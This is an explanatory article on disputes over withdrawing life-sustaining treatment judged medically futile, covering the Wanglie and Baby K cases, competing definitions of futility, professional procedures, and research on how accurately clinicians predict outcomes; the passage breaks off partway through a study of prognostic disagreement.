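# Medical futility and the withdrawal of life support against a family's objections

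## What is a dispute over futile treatment?

A dispute over futile treatment arises when doctors want to stop life-sustaining treatment because they judge that it does the patient no good, but the patient or the patient's family wants it to continue. These disputes occur regularly in intensive care. Usually the patient cannot speak, and both sides believe they are acting for the patient.

*Surrogate Selection* (Pope, 2010), an article on American law, gives a typical example, a case that the *New England Journal of Medicine* put to its readers in 2009. A 56-year-old homeless man had a seizure, and doctors found that an artery in his brain had burst. They put him on a ventilator and drained the fluid that was pressing on his brain, but three days later he was no better. Two specialists put the chance of a long-term persistent vegetative state, in which a person is awake at times but shows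 no awareness, at 80 to 90%, and the chance of any recovery at 5 to 10%. At best he would be severely disabled and depend on others for his care. His mother, brother and son agreed that he would not want to live like that, but the son called him "a fighter" who would want aggressive care until the outlook was much more certain. Treatment therefore continued for three more weeks, with no real change. Meanwhile, a counsellor from a homeless shelter, who had talked with the man at least every two weeks, reported that he had wanted no aggressive care "when his time came". The doctors now wanted to stop the ventilator and keep him comfortable, and his mother and brother agreed. The son objected and also asked for an operation on the artery.

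State law made the son his father's surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who cannot. Patients can also appoint a surrogate in advance, and a court can name one, often called a guardian or conservator. On the other side was the treating team, the doctors and nurses who have to carry out the decision. When a team and a surrogate cannot agree, they can turn to the hospital's ethics committee, which reviews disputed treatment decisions. Its opinion is usually only advice, though in Texas it has legal effect. A court is the last resort. *When a Surrogate Decision-Maker Wants Medically Futile Treatment* (Wiesen, Donatelli and colleagues, 2021) lists the steps that the American Medical Association recommends: settling early what would count as futile, trying to decide jointly, bringing in a consultant or patient representative, going to the ethics committee, and looking for another doctor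 or hospital willing to take over. Most disputes end at one of these steps. Pope notes that many of the readers who voted in the journal's online poll wanted to override the son but would not have done it because they were worried about the law.

The ventilator in this case is a life-sustaining treatment, which means doctors expect the patient to die without it. Dialysis and tube feeding are other examples. Withholding such a treatment means not starting it, and withdrawing it means stopping it once it has begun. A do-not-resuscitate order is an advance decision to withhold treatment, so staff will not try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. The son feared unilateral withdrawal, in which the hospital stops treatment without the agreement of the patient or the surrogate. Palliative care relieves pain, breathlessness and distress. It can be given alongside the ventilator and continues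 after the ventilator stops, so a team that proposes withdrawing life support still plans to look after the patient.

A surrogate must decide according to the patient's wishes or interests, not personal preference. If the patient left an advance directive (a statement of what treatment they want or refuse later) that fits the situation, the surrogate's job is to see that the doctors follow it. Few patients leave one that fits. American law then generally turns to substituted judgement, in which the surrogate tries to infer what the patient would have chosen from what they said and how they lived. Without reliable evidence of that, the surrogate considers the patient's best interests, weighing pain, the chance of benefit and the life that treatment could preserve. English law uses best interests throughout, and counts the patient's known wishes and values among them. The choice of standard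 may settle little. In the homeless man's case, the son's description of a fighter and the counsellor's report are both evidence for a substituted judgement, but they support opposite conclusions.

Disputes over brain death look much like futility disputes, but in a futility dispute everyone accepts that the patient is alive. When doctors declare a patient brain-dead, meaning that the brain has irreversibly stopped working, the hospital's position is that there is no living patient left to treat, even though a ventilator keeps the heart beating. ABC News' *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026) covers a case in which parents sued a Houston hospital to stop it from testing whether their daughter was brain-dead after she drowned in a hotel pool. A patient in a vegetative state, by contrast, has a working brain stem and may even breathe unaided.

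### Refusing treatment and demanding it

A competent patient may refuse almost any treatment, even one that would save their life. It is much less settled whether a patient may demand a treatment that the doctors do not want to give, and disputes over futile treatment arise from that difference.

In an essay in the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Helga Wanglie*, the ethicists Robert Veatch and Carol Mason Spicer argue that autonomy supports a right to refuse treatment but not a right to receive it. Refusal is a liberty right, because the patient simply ends the relationship and nobody else has to do anything. A demand for treatment requires someone else's work, and if autonomy is the governing principle, the doctor has some claim to it too and may also end the relationship. Veatch and Spicer still believe that a doctor must sometimes give life-prolonging treatment against his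 or her conscience, but they base this duty on other grounds, partly on a social contract under which the medical profession controls the technology. In a companion essay, Michael Rie, who directed a surgical intensive care unit, starts from the same asymmetry but concludes that a doctor who cannot in good conscience go on should be able to withdraw consent, much as a patient can.

Under American law, Wiesen and colleagues write, physicians are generally not obliged to give treatment that they judge inappropriate, unless a statute or their own undertaking creates a duty. In most of medicine this causes little trouble, since a patient who is refused an antibiotic for a virus can try another doctor. *Abandoning “Futility” for Bioethical Discourse* (2008), an essay on a bioethics blog, places the difficulty in cases where the patient is near death and cannot easily go elsewhere. If a man is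 unconscious and on a ventilator, his son can move him only if another hospital agrees to take him, and the doctors there may well agree with the first hospital's doctors.

The famous early cases in the United States were about refusing treatment. Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, fell into a vegetative state in 1975. Her doctor thought it wrong to remove her ventilator, and her father had to go to the Supreme Court of New Jersey to win the power to have it stopped. Nancy Cruzan's family in Missouri fought for years to end her tube feeding, and she died in December 1990 after they won. By 1993, when Veatch and Spicer's essay came out in Health Progress, a journal of Catholic health care, the debate had reversed, and some patients and families were insisting on treatment that their carers thought useless. Two court cases were the main cause of this change.

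### Helga Wanglie

Helga Wanglie, an 86-year-old retired teacher, fell at home in Minneapolis in December 1989 and broke her hip. On 1 January 1990 she went from a nursing home to Hennepin County Medical Center, a public hospital, because she was struggling to breathe. Doctors put her on a ventilator and spent months trying to wean her off it. According to Miles, the hospital's ethics consultant, she recognised her family but could not communicate clearly. In May she moved to a long-term care hospital, where her heart stopped during another attempt at weaning. Staff restarted it, but the lack of oxygen had severely and permanently damaged her brain. When a doctor at a third hospital suggested that it might be time to withdraw life support, her family had her moved back to Hennepin. Two weeks later, doctors there concluded that she was in a persistent vegetative state.

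According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital or Family* (1991), the family accepted that staff would not restart her heart if it stopped again. But they would not let the doctors remove the ventilator, and in the autumn they also refused to move her to another hospital. "Only He who gave life has the right to take life," her husband Oliver, a retired lawyer, told the paper. He acknowledged that she might never improve. The staff were also under strain. Colen's *In Minn., New Ethical Ripple* (1991) reports that her primary nurse asked on some nights not to look after her because he had been dreaming about her.

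The ventilator kept her alive, but the hospital argued that it did her no good because she would never be aware of the life it prolonged. The county's board of commissioners voted four to three to let the hospital go to court, and lawyers filed the papers on 8 February 1991. They asked the judge to replace the family with a professional conservator, who would then decide about the ventilator, rather than seek permission to turn it off or a ruling that doctors need not provide it. Oliver Wanglie asked to be his wife's guardian. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Asks Court to OK Turning Off Respirator*, the county's lawyer argued at the hearing in May that Wanglie had a conflict of interest because he received her pension and Social Security payments. Cost was not formally at issue. Her care cost some $800,000 over about seventeen months, but her insurers were paying, and her health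 plan had declared publicly that cost should not be a factor.

Judge Patricia Belois appointed the husband under guardianship law to speak for Helga Wanglie, in an order that Pope dates to 28 June 1991. She wrote that no "Court order to continue or stop any medical treatment" had been made or requested, and she treated the question of whether such an order would be proper as speculative. Helga Wanglie died of multiple organ failure on 4 July.

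People often describe the case as a victory for the family, which it was in practice, but it established little law. The hospital's strategy required it to show that Oliver Wanglie was the wrong person to decide for his wife, and the evidence for that was poor. She had left no written instructions. He maintained that she had told him "many times" that she did not want her life cut short, but Steven Miles told the Los Angeles Times that the family had mentioned no such statement until the hospital announced that it was going to court. That timing weakens the claim, though the philosopher Felicia Ackerman, in another of the essays from the Center for Practical Bioethics, points out that nobody reported Wanglie's wife saying the opposite, so it was the family's word "against nobody's". Pope finds the same weakness in the strategy generally. In 2008 and 2009, courts from New York to California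 did replace surrogates who demanded aggressive treatment, but a hospital has to show that the surrogate is departing from the patient's wishes or interests, and often the surrogate is asking for what the patient would have wanted.

### Baby K

In the second case, a court had to rule on the treatment itself, though it did so on a ground that had little to do with futility. Baby K, whose name the courts kept private, was born in Virginia in October 1992 with anencephaly, a malformation in which much of the brain and skull are missing. Her brain stem ran her reflexes and basic bodily functions, but she had no cerebrum and so was permanently unconscious. Doctors ventilated her at birth, partly to confirm the diagnosis and give her mother time to understand it. The trial court found in *Matter of Baby K* that within days they were urging the mother to accept a do-not-resuscitate order. Most infants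 with anencephaly die within days, and the doctors recommended only warmth, food and fluids. The mother, a Christian who believed that God should decide when her daughter died, insisted on a ventilator whenever the child could not breathe.

The hospital tried to transfer Baby K, but every nearby hospital with a children's intensive care unit declined to take her. She improved enough to go to a nursing home, but came back three times in respiratory distress. After the second readmission, the hospital sued for a declaration that it did not have to ventilate her. Her father sided with the hospital, although he had had little to do with her, and so did her guardian ad litem, whom the court had appointed to represent her interests. The trial judge ruled against them, and they appealed.

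On 10 February 1994, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the ruling by two votes to one. It based its decision on the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act (EMTALA), which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hospitals from turning away emergency patients who could not pay. Under the act, a hospital must screen anyone who comes to its emergency department and, if it finds an emergency, either stabilise the patient or arrange a proper transfer. The hospital conceded that Baby K's breathing crises were emergencies and that only ventilation would stabilise her. No other hospital would accept her. In the majority opinion, *In the Matter of Baby "K"*, Wilkins (1994) treated these facts as almost decisive.

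The hospital's best argument was that it need only treat Baby K as it would treat any infant with anencephaly. Wilkins replied that the emergency was her failure to breathe, and that the hospital would ventilate any other baby who stopped breathing. The hospital also argued that ventilation went beyond the normal standard of care for infants with anencephaly, but Wilkins answered that Congress had written no such exception. Finally, the hospital relied on a Virginia statute under which doctors need not give treatment they consider "medically or ethically inappropriate". Wilkins held that federal law overrode the statute to the extent that the statute applied at all.

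Judge Sprouse dissented. He thought the relevant condition was anencephaly, and that the breathing crises were only episodes of it. He also did not believe Congress had meant judges to supervise treatment decisions for a dying child when nobody had tried to turn away a poor patient. This is a persuasive account of what Congress intended in 1986. But the wording of the act supported the majority, which expressly declined to consider whether treating such infants was morally right. The holding is also narrower than it may seem, since it concerned a patient arriving in an emergency and not one like Helga Wanglie, whom a hospital had been ventilating for months. The trial judge had gone further and found that refusing to ventilate Baby K because of her anencephaly would be unlawful discrimination against a disabled person. The appeals court did not decide that question.

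Virginia law has since moved towards the doctors' position. Under a 2018 amendment, quoted in UNLV's *Chapter 5.C*, a doctor who finds a treatment inappropriate must give the family 14 days to arrange a transfer, and may then stop the treatment if no one will take the patient. Any party can ask a court to review the decision. On Wilkins's reasoning, EMTALA would still override that permission wherever it applies. Texas enacted its own procedure in 1999. English judges rule directly on whether treatment should continue, as they did for two small children, Charlie Gard and Alfie Evans. In *Medical Futility & Non-Beneficial Treatment Cases*, a list that runs to 2026, Pope still describes the legality of stopping life-sustaining treatment without consent as uncertain.

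## What does it mean to call treatment futile?

Helga Wanglie's doctors and her husband disagreed about whether life without awareness did her any good, and no further test on her could have settled that. Veatch and Spicer argue in *Physicians Should Not Be Allowed To Refuse to Treat* that in almost all disputes over "futile" care, both sides expect the same effect from the treatment but disagree about whether that effect has any value.

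A treatment can be futile only in relation to some goal. Wiesen and colleagues describe a 92-year-old man with metastatic prostate cancer and sepsis, on a ventilator, whose doctors expect no meaningful recovery. Intensive care is not strictly futile if he wants to stay alive whatever his quality of life, because it is keeping him alive, but it may well be futile if he wants to be able to talk to his son again.

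Doctors and ethicists use the word "futile" in four main senses. To see how these senses differ, suppose a patient is in Helga Wanglie's position and her doctors are right that she will never be aware again. Her ventilator works, and she may live for a long time on it.

A treatment is physiologically futile if it cannot produce its intended bodily effect. *Medical futility and its challenges*, a review of the literature, gives the example of an antibiotic for a viral infection. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* (2024) adds resuscitation of a patient whose heart has stopped because of massive, irreversible bleeding. This sense is narrow. CBHD's *Futility Recast*, an essay from a Christian bioethics centre, compares two patients whose hearts stop. One is already on the highest ventilator settings and the highest doses of drugs to support blood pressure, so resuscitation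 will not restore the circulation. The other is dying of widespread cancer, and resuscitation may restart the heart for a while, so it is not physiologically futile. The unconscious woman's ventilator is not physiologically futile either, because it moves air through her lungs as intended.

Quantitative futility means that the chance of the desired effect is too small. Whether treatment is futile in this sense for the woman on the ventilator depends on which effect someone wants. Her chance of being alive next week may be close to 100%, while her chance of waking is zero.

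A treatment is qualitatively futile when it produces its effect but the effect is not worth having for the patient. The review's example is a successful resuscitation that leaves the patient in a vegetative state. Wanglie's doctors made this kind of claim. Whether her ventilator was futile in this sense depends on whether unconscious life had value for her, as Oliver Wanglie believed it did.

The last sense is imminent-demise futility, which Bioethics Today's *What is Therapeutic Futility?* credits to the ethicists Baruch Brody and Amir Halevy. Treatment is futile in this sense when the patient's decline is irreversible and death is close, even if the treatment may do some bodily good. A ventilator may be futile in this sense for a man whose organs are all failing and who will die tonight, but not for the unconscious woman, who is stable. Her doctors have grounds to call the ventilator futile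 only in the qualitative sense, or in the quantitative sense if the goal is awareness.

### The 100-case rule

In 1990 the physician Lawrence Schneiderman and the ethicists Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed the best-known definition. It has a quantitative part and a qualitative part, and a doctor need not offer a treatment that is futile under either. Under the quantitative part, a treatment is futile if doctors conclude, from their own experience, their colleagues' experience or published data, that it has been useless in the last 100 cases. Under the qualitative part, a treatment is futile if it merely preserves permanent unconsciousness or cannot end the patient's total dependence on intensive care. Keeping the woman on the ventilator is futile under the qualitative part, no matter how reliably the machine works.

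Schneiderman and his co-authors chose a number because no run of failures can prove that the next attempt will fail, so a doctor who waited for proof would never stop. They also wanted doctors to remember the patients for whom the treatment fails. If resuscitation has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, a doctor who always attempts it puts 99 patients through a painful procedure, often with broken ribs, for each one who benefits.

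A hundred failures in a row are weaker evidence than they sound. If a treatment succeeds with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A treatment that works 1% of the time will therefore fail 100 times running with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which so long a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

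(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

After n straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 straight failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, as Schneiderman himself acknowledged. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 straight failures.

A doctor who has seen 100 failures does not know that the chance of success is below 1%, yet others often restate the rule as a 1% threshold. The ethics council of the American Medical Association (AMA) did so in a 1996 report, reprinted in the AMA's *Medically Ineffective Interventions* (2022), and *Medical futility and its challenges* also puts quantitative futility at a chance below 1%.

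The rule also requires 100 cases that resemble the present one. There are plenty if every cancer patient whose heart stopped in hospital counts, but the family may point out that this patient is younger than most of them or has a different cancer. Accounting for each difference leaves fewer cases. With 20 similar patients, all of whom died, the upper bound on the survival rate is about 14%.

There is also little agreement on where the line should be. A Japanese survey, *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, asked doctors and laypeople what chance of success would make a treatment futile. About 41% of the doctors and 34% of the laypeople named no threshold. Among the rest, doctors' answers ranged from 0 to 80% and laypeople's from 0 to 95%. The median was 10% in both groups, far above the 1% that people usually associate with the 100-case rule. One layperson in six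 chose 0%, compared with about one doctor in fourteen. Overall, answers varied more within each group than between them, which makes it hard to treat any single figure as the profession's standard.

### The charge of hidden values

Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader replied to the proposal in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992. Their central complaint about futility, quoted by Solomon, Lewis and colleagues in *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, was that "its promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled". When a doctor calls a treatment futile, a family is likely to hear a medical finding. In most cases the doctor has also decided which goal counts and what chance of reaching it is worth pursuing, and the word hides both decisions. Truog and his co-authors made an exception for physiological futility, because there the doctor is only predicting what the body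 will do.

Truog (2009), in *Medical Futility*, restates the point with a phrase from the ethicist Arthur Caplan, who called these disputes arguments about "odds and ends". They concern how likely success must be, and how good the outcome must be, for treatment to be worthwhile. A doctor may know that a treatment has a one in a thousand chance of success, or that a survivor will have moderately severe cognitive disabilities. But Truog observes that nobody learns in medical school whether such a chance or such a life is worth having.

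In response, Schneiderman defended the 100-case rule as a reasonable point of agreement for people who have to act without certainty, without claiming that it was free of values. He also argued that physiological futility is not neutral. Counting a treatment as worthwhile whenever it moves blood or air makes the organ, rather than the patient, the object of medicine, which is also a value judgement. He pointed to diabetes, where doctors had assumed that strict control of blood sugar must help patients because it improved the measurement. In trials among people with type 2 diabetes, strict control did not reduce deaths and caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. In his view, a benefit has to be something the patient can appreciate, and a permanently unconscious patient can appreciate nothing. He also thought that doctors who lack an agreed definition still make futility judgements,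 but privately.

This answer succeeds against the idea that doctors can avoid value judgements by sticking to physiology, but it is less successful as a defence of the qualitative definition. If every definition contains a value judgement, defenders of the qualitative one still have to show why the profession's judgement should govern a patient who held a different one. The diabetes example doesn't show this, because the patients in those trials presumably shared their doctors' goal of longer life and fewer complications, whereas Oliver Wanglie and the hospital had no shared goal.

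### How a forecast becomes a decision

A small calculation shows where the values enter. Let p be the chance that continued treatment succeeds, B the benefit to the patient if it does, and H the burden on the patient if it fails. B and H are in the same arbitrary units, and stopping counts as zero. The expected value of continuing is the benefit and the burden, each weighted by its probability:

pB − (1 − p)H

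Stopping is better when this is negative, which happens when

p < H/(B + H)

Suppose that success is worth 20 units and that failed treatment imposes a burden of 1 on the patient. Continuing then has a positive expected value only if the chance of success is above 1/21, or 4.8%. If the burden is 5 units instead, the threshold is 5/25, or 20%. For a patient with a 10% chance, continuing has an expected value of 1.1 in the first case and −2.5 in the second, so the calculation favors continuing only in the first.

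The homeless man with the burst artery had a 5 to 10% chance of any recovery, a range entirely between these two thresholds. His doctors could tell his family that figure, what weeks on a ventilator involve, and how disabled he would be at best. But to assign values to B and H, someone has to know how he would have weighed a severely disabled life against weeks of aggressive treatment, and his son and the counsellor disagreed about this.

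Anyone who sets a fixed percentage as the threshold for futility is choosing a ratio between the benefit of success (B) and the burden of failure (H). A 1% threshold is correct only if success is worth 99 times the burden of failure, and a 10% threshold only if it is worth nine times that burden. We have no reason to expect either ratio to hold for every patient, or for both a painful operation and a course of antibiotics.

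The model uses a single value, B, for recovery, although recovery comes in degrees. It also ignores time. Burdens build up day by day while the prognosis becomes clearer, so doctors and families can often try a treatment for a week and then decide again. Nor does the model account for differences in how people regard long odds. Truog compares desperately ill patients to people who buy lottery tickets and asks whether any chance is too small to hope for when the alternative is death.

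A more basic limit is that the calculation cannot show what counts as a benefit, which matters when a patient is permanently unconscious. If the only benefit is waking up, p is zero. But if she feels nothing, H may also be zero, in which case continuing and stopping are equal. Her doctors would then need another reason to stop, such as her dignity, her earlier wishes, or the burden on other people. If being alive is itself the benefit, as it was for Oliver Wanglie, p is close to one and the calculation favours continuing for as long as the ventilator works.

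### The AMA turns to procedure

By the mid-1990s the AMA had concluded that it could not solve the problem with a definition. Its ethics council reviewed the proposed definitions in the 1996 report and found difficulties with each. A numerical threshold depends on what someone counts as success. Bodily function alone is a poor measure, because working kidneys are worth less to a patient who can no longer relate to anyone. The council also considered ruling out treatment intended to prolong dying, but families sometimes have good reason to want that, such as when a relative is travelling to the bedside. It called futility an "inherently" value-laden judgement and warned hospitals not to use it as a cover for rationing, which means withholding effective treatments because they cost too much.

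The council recommended a seven-step process for every hospital to adopt, rather than a definition. Under this process, a dispute that discussion cannot resolve goes to the ethics committee. If the committee sides with the patient and the doctor still disagrees, another doctor in the hospital may take over. If it sides with the doctor, the hospital may look for another institution to take the patient. When no transfer is possible, "the intervention need not be offered." One aim was to settle disputes without going to court.

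Under this process, a family loses the dispute if the committee supports the doctor and no other hospital will take the patient, even if nobody has shown that the treatment is futile in any agreed sense. The decision still depends on a value judgement, which the committee now makes.

The AMA kept this approach when it rewrote its guidance in 2016 as part of a general revision of its ethics code. Opinion 5.5, *Medically Ineffective Interventions*, states that a "single, universal definition of futility" is impossible because the meaning depends on the patient's values and goals. Under the opinion, doctors need not provide an intervention that, in their best judgement, cannot reasonably be expected to bring the intended clinical benefit or achieve the agreed goals of care, and patients have a right to appeal when the review goes against them. The wording had not changed as of July 2026.

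### The 2015 statement of the critical-care societies

Five professional societies whose members work in intensive care tried to combine a strict definition of futility with a procedure. Bosslet, Pope and colleagues (2015) wrote *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* for the American Thoracic Society, the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, the American College of Chest Physicians, the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine and the Society of Critical Care Medicine. Truog and Baruch Brody helped write the statement, which uses "futile" in Truog's narrow sense.

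Bosslet and colleagues sort disputed requests for treatment into three categories. "Futile" applies only to interventions that cannot achieve their physiological goal, and doctors should not provide them. The second category covers treatments already addressed by law or settled public policy. Some are legally proscribed, such as a transplant that would break the rules for allocating organs. Others are legally discretionary, meaning that a law or court ruling expressly permits doctors to refuse them. The remaining disputed treatments are "potentially inappropriate." They have at least some chance of achieving the effect the patient or surrogate wants, but clinicians believe that competing ethical considerations justify withholding them.

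Most real disputes fall into this last category. The examples in the American Thoracic Society's *Managing Requests for Inappropriate Therapies*, a pocket guide, include starting dialysis for a patient in a persistent vegetative state and continuing a ventilator for a patient with widespread cancer. The unconscious woman's ventilator would belong here too. If her family insists on it after intensive discussion, the clinicians should not simply announce that it is futile. They should go through seven steps, which Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units* (2015) sets out:

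1. Bring in expert consultants to keep negotiating while the process runs.
2. Give the surrogate notice of the process.
3. Obtain a second medical opinion.
4. Have an interdisciplinary hospital committee review the case.
5. Offer the surrogate the chance to transfer the patient to another institution.
6. Tell the surrogate about the opportunity to appeal outside the hospital.
7. Carry out the decision.

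If the patient is deteriorating too quickly to complete every step, and the clinicians are highly certain that the request is outside accepted practice, they should refuse it and complete as many steps as they can. The outside appeal, generally to a court, is an important difference from the AMA's 1996 process. A judge may overrule the hospital, and the family has to hear about that option before treatment stops.

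Critics doubt that the appeal and the transfer protect families much in practice. *Futility Recast*, written from experience in intensive care, calls the likelihood of finding another hospital "vanishingly small", since most intensive care doctors will agree with the first team and administrators will not want the patient. Going to court is slow and may cost more than a family can afford. The essay also argues that the societies have "simply renamed" futility.

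The charge of renaming is only partly fair, because a doctor who says "potentially inappropriate" admits that the treatment might do what the family wants and that the objection to it is ethical. But the new term does not specify when that objection is good enough. *Physicians' perspective on potentially non-beneficial treatment when assessing patients with advanced disease* points out that the statement gives no guidance on how large a chance justifies treatment. *Perceived potentially inappropriate treatment in the PICU* (2024), a paper on children's intensive care, says that whether a treatment meets the definition is a matter of perception, so researchers cannot measure it objectively. In *Intractable Disagreements About Futility*, the paediatrician John Lantos doubts that better wording would help and thinks that families and doctors need to trust each other more.

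In *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions*, written in 2016 for the ethics committee of the SCCM, one of the five societies, Kon, Shepard and colleagues noted that the joint statement had given examples but no clear definition. They proposed that intensive care is generally inappropriate unless the patient can reasonably be expected to improve enough both to survive outside an acute hospital and to perceive the benefits of treatment. This is very close to the qualitative part of the 1990 definition. The unconscious woman might survive in a long-term care facility, but her ventilator would be inappropriate because she would never perceive any benefit.

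Kon and colleagues based the definition partly on surveys of what people want. In three studies, over 95% of doctors said they would refuse resuscitation or a ventilator if they had severe brain damage. In another, 94% of patients with chronic lung disease would not want a ventilator in a permanent coma, but among homeless people the figure was 58%. A family demanding treatment may well be speaking for someone like the 42% of homeless people who did not reject the ventilator. The committee also left out research from Asia and the Middle East because, it said, people there tend to have different standards of futility. This makes agreement look wider than it is, particularly for hospitals whose patients come from those regions. Kon and colleagues do not present the definition as binding, and they allow exceptions, such as keeping a dying woman alive until her daughter arrives. They also expect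 some families to object, and tell clinicians to return to the seven steps when that happens.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine still posted this definition in June 2026, and *Admission to intensive care*, a paper from that month on very old patients, called it compelling. The older meanings are also still in use. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* (2026), which concerns patients with severe brain injuries, describes clinicians who call treatment futile when the chance of death reaches 90 or 95%. Under the 2015 statement, a treatment that might save one patient in ten or twenty is not futile.

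## How reliable are the judgements behind a finding of futility?

Researchers can test a finding of futility by comparing the doctor's forecast with what later happened to the patient, and by checking whether other clinicians caring for the same patient share the doctor's value judgement.

### How often doctors think treatment is futile

*The frequency and cost of treatment perceived to be futile* (Huynh, Kleerup and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known count of treatment that doctors judged futile. Every day for three months, the researchers asked 36 specialists in five intensive care units at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to classify their patients' treatment as futile, probably futile or not futile. The questionnaire did not define futility, but it offered five possible reasons for judging treatment futile, which the researchers had drawn from a discussion among 13 clinicians.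 A doctor could choose several.

Of the 1,136 patients, 123 (11%) received treatment that a specialist called futile on at least one day before any move to palliative care. For another 98 (8.6%), the worst rating was "probably futile". Eighty-four of the 123 died in hospital and 20 more died within six months, a six-month mortality of 85%. The 19 survivors remained in severely compromised health. Huynh and colleagues put the cost of the futile days at $2.6 million. Tran (2014) writes in *Futile Care in the ICU* that this was 3.5% of hospital costs for all the patients studied, and that stopping earlier might save little of it because most intensive care costs are fixed.

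The 85% is not a measure of accuracy, because deaths can test the claim that death was imminent but not the reason doctors gave most often, that the burdens grossly outweighed the benefits (58%). Tran lists four other reasons: treatment could not achieve the patient's goals (51%), death was imminent (37%), the patient would never survive outside intensive care (36%), or the patient was permanently unconscious (30%). A patient who died after two months may have had weeks that the family valued, and one who was alive at six months may have been unconscious throughout, as the doctor expected.

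Counts of futile treatment from elsewhere vary with the definition and the patients included. The review *Going beyond “bad news”* cites an Australian study of three hospitals in which 12.1% of end-of-life admissions involved futile treatment, and another analysis in which 3.4% of patients met the definition. In the Japanese survey that asked about thresholds, *Can physicians’ judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, 88% of 401 doctors had given treatment they thought futile, and 8.5% did so almost every day.

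### Whether clinicians agree about the same patient

Nurses in the UCLA system answered the same question about 1,086 of the patients. *Concordance of Nurses and Physicians* reports that the nurses identified 110 patients and the doctors 113, but often not the same ones. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.46. If that figure is for patients rather than daily ratings, only about half the patients identified by one group were also identified by the other.

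Hospital mortality was highest, at 76%, among patients whom both the doctor and the nurse had identified. It was 57% among those whom only the doctor had identified and 32% among those whom only the nurse had. A hospital that relied only on its nurses' judgements would therefore have acted on weaker forecasts, though nurses, who spend long hours at the bedside, may be judging suffering rather than survival.

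Trainees were also quicker to call treatment futile. *Differences Between Attendings’ and Fellows’ Perceptions of Futile Treatment* (Neville, Wiley and colleagues, 2015) compared the UCLA specialists with 14 fellows, who are qualified doctors training in intensive care. The fellows judged treatment futile for 20.8% of their patients, and the specialists for 10.9%. Fellows became more likely to make the judgement by their second day on the unit, and specialists by their fourth. Six months later, 38% of the patients identified by fellows were alive, compared with 15% of those identified by specialists. So it matters who signs the form and how long that person has known the patient. Neville and colleagues point out that this time starts again from zero whenever a new doctor comes on duty.

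Seniority seems to matter less when doctors only have to predict whether the patient will die. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, experience made no difference to how well doctors predicted death in hospital. Judging treatment futile requires more than predicting death, which may explain why the UCLA trainees differed from their seniors.

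### Predicting death and later function

In *Power and limitations of daily prognostications of death*, Meadow, Pohlman and colleagues (2011) asked the doctors and nurses of 560 intensive care patients each day whether the patient would die in hospital or survive to be discharged. At least one person predicted death for 206 patients, of whom 107 (52%) died in hospital. Of the 94 patients for whom everyone asked on a given day predicted death, 79 (84%) died in hospital and 15 survived to be discharged. Among patients who stayed four days or more, 75% had conflicting predictions.

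Many of those survivors did not live long. In a later group of 350 patients who had spent at least 72 hours in intensive care, more than one clinician predicted death for 120 patients, and 112 (93%) were dead within six months. Only about 4% of the 120 were alive and largely able to look after themselves. When a team predicts death in hospital, the patient often lives longer than predicted but does not recover, and that error in timing matters to a family that wants a few months at home.

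Discrimination measures how well predictions across a whole group of patients separate those who will die from those who will live. Researchers usually report it as the AUROC, or C statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had been given a higher predicted risk of death than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In five intensive care units in Philadelphia, 47 doctors and 128 nurses predicted outcomes for 303 patients between the third and sixth day of intensive care. In predicting death within six months, the doctors scored 0.76 and the nurses 0.69. The doctors scored 0.90 when they felt confident, but they felt confident about fewer than half of the patients. They scored 0.72 in predicting whether a survivor would be able to use the toilet without help, and 0.61 in predicting whether a survivor would be able to think clearly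 and solve everyday problems. The nurses scored 0.55 on that last question, which was no better than chance.

Doctors therefore had the most trouble predicting patients' mental life, which is often what matters most in a futility dispute. The Philadelphia question was about ordinary thinking in survivors, and permanent unconsciousness may be easier to predict. But predicting that a patient will survive with severe cognitive impairment is the kind of forecast on which doctors did worst.

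The share of correct predictions can be a misleading measure of reliability. *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that doctors in a Shanghai unit correctly predicted 90.1% of outcomes at 28 days, and nurses 64.4%. But in any unit where 10% of patients die, someone who predicts that every patient will survive will be right 90% of the time without identifying any of the deaths.

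### Why families doubt the forecast

Families often suspect that doctors cannot predict as well as they claim. In *Surrogate decision makers' responses to physicians' predictions of medical futility*, Zier, Burack and colleagues (2009) interviewed surrogates for 50 patients at three California hospitals, and 64% doubted that doctors could predict futility accurately. In a hypothetical case, 32% would continue life support when the chance of survival was under 1%, and 18% would continue even if the doctor believed there was no chance.

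More accurate forecasts might persuade some of the first group, but they would do little to persuade surrogates who accept that the doctor sees no chance and still want treatment to continue. Surrogates with religious objections to futility had about four times the odds of asking for continued treatment. Those whose objections were secular or came from experience were no more likely to ask for it than other surrogates. The study included only 50 people, so the true odds ratio for religious objections could lie anywhere between 1.2 and 14.

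A larger study, *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis* (White, Ernecoff and colleagues, 2016), measured how much doctors' and families' estimates differ. It included 229 surrogates and 99 doctors of 174 patients in San Francisco. On the patient's fifth day on a ventilator, the doctor and surrogate separately estimated the chance that the patient would leave hospital alive, and the surrogate also guessed the doctor's estimate. This guess makes it possible to separate misunderstanding of the doctor's view from disagreement with it. For example, if the doctor's estimate is 20%, the surrogate thinks it is 30%, and the surrogate's own estimate is 60%, then 10 percentage points of the gap are misunderstanding and 30 are a difference of belief.

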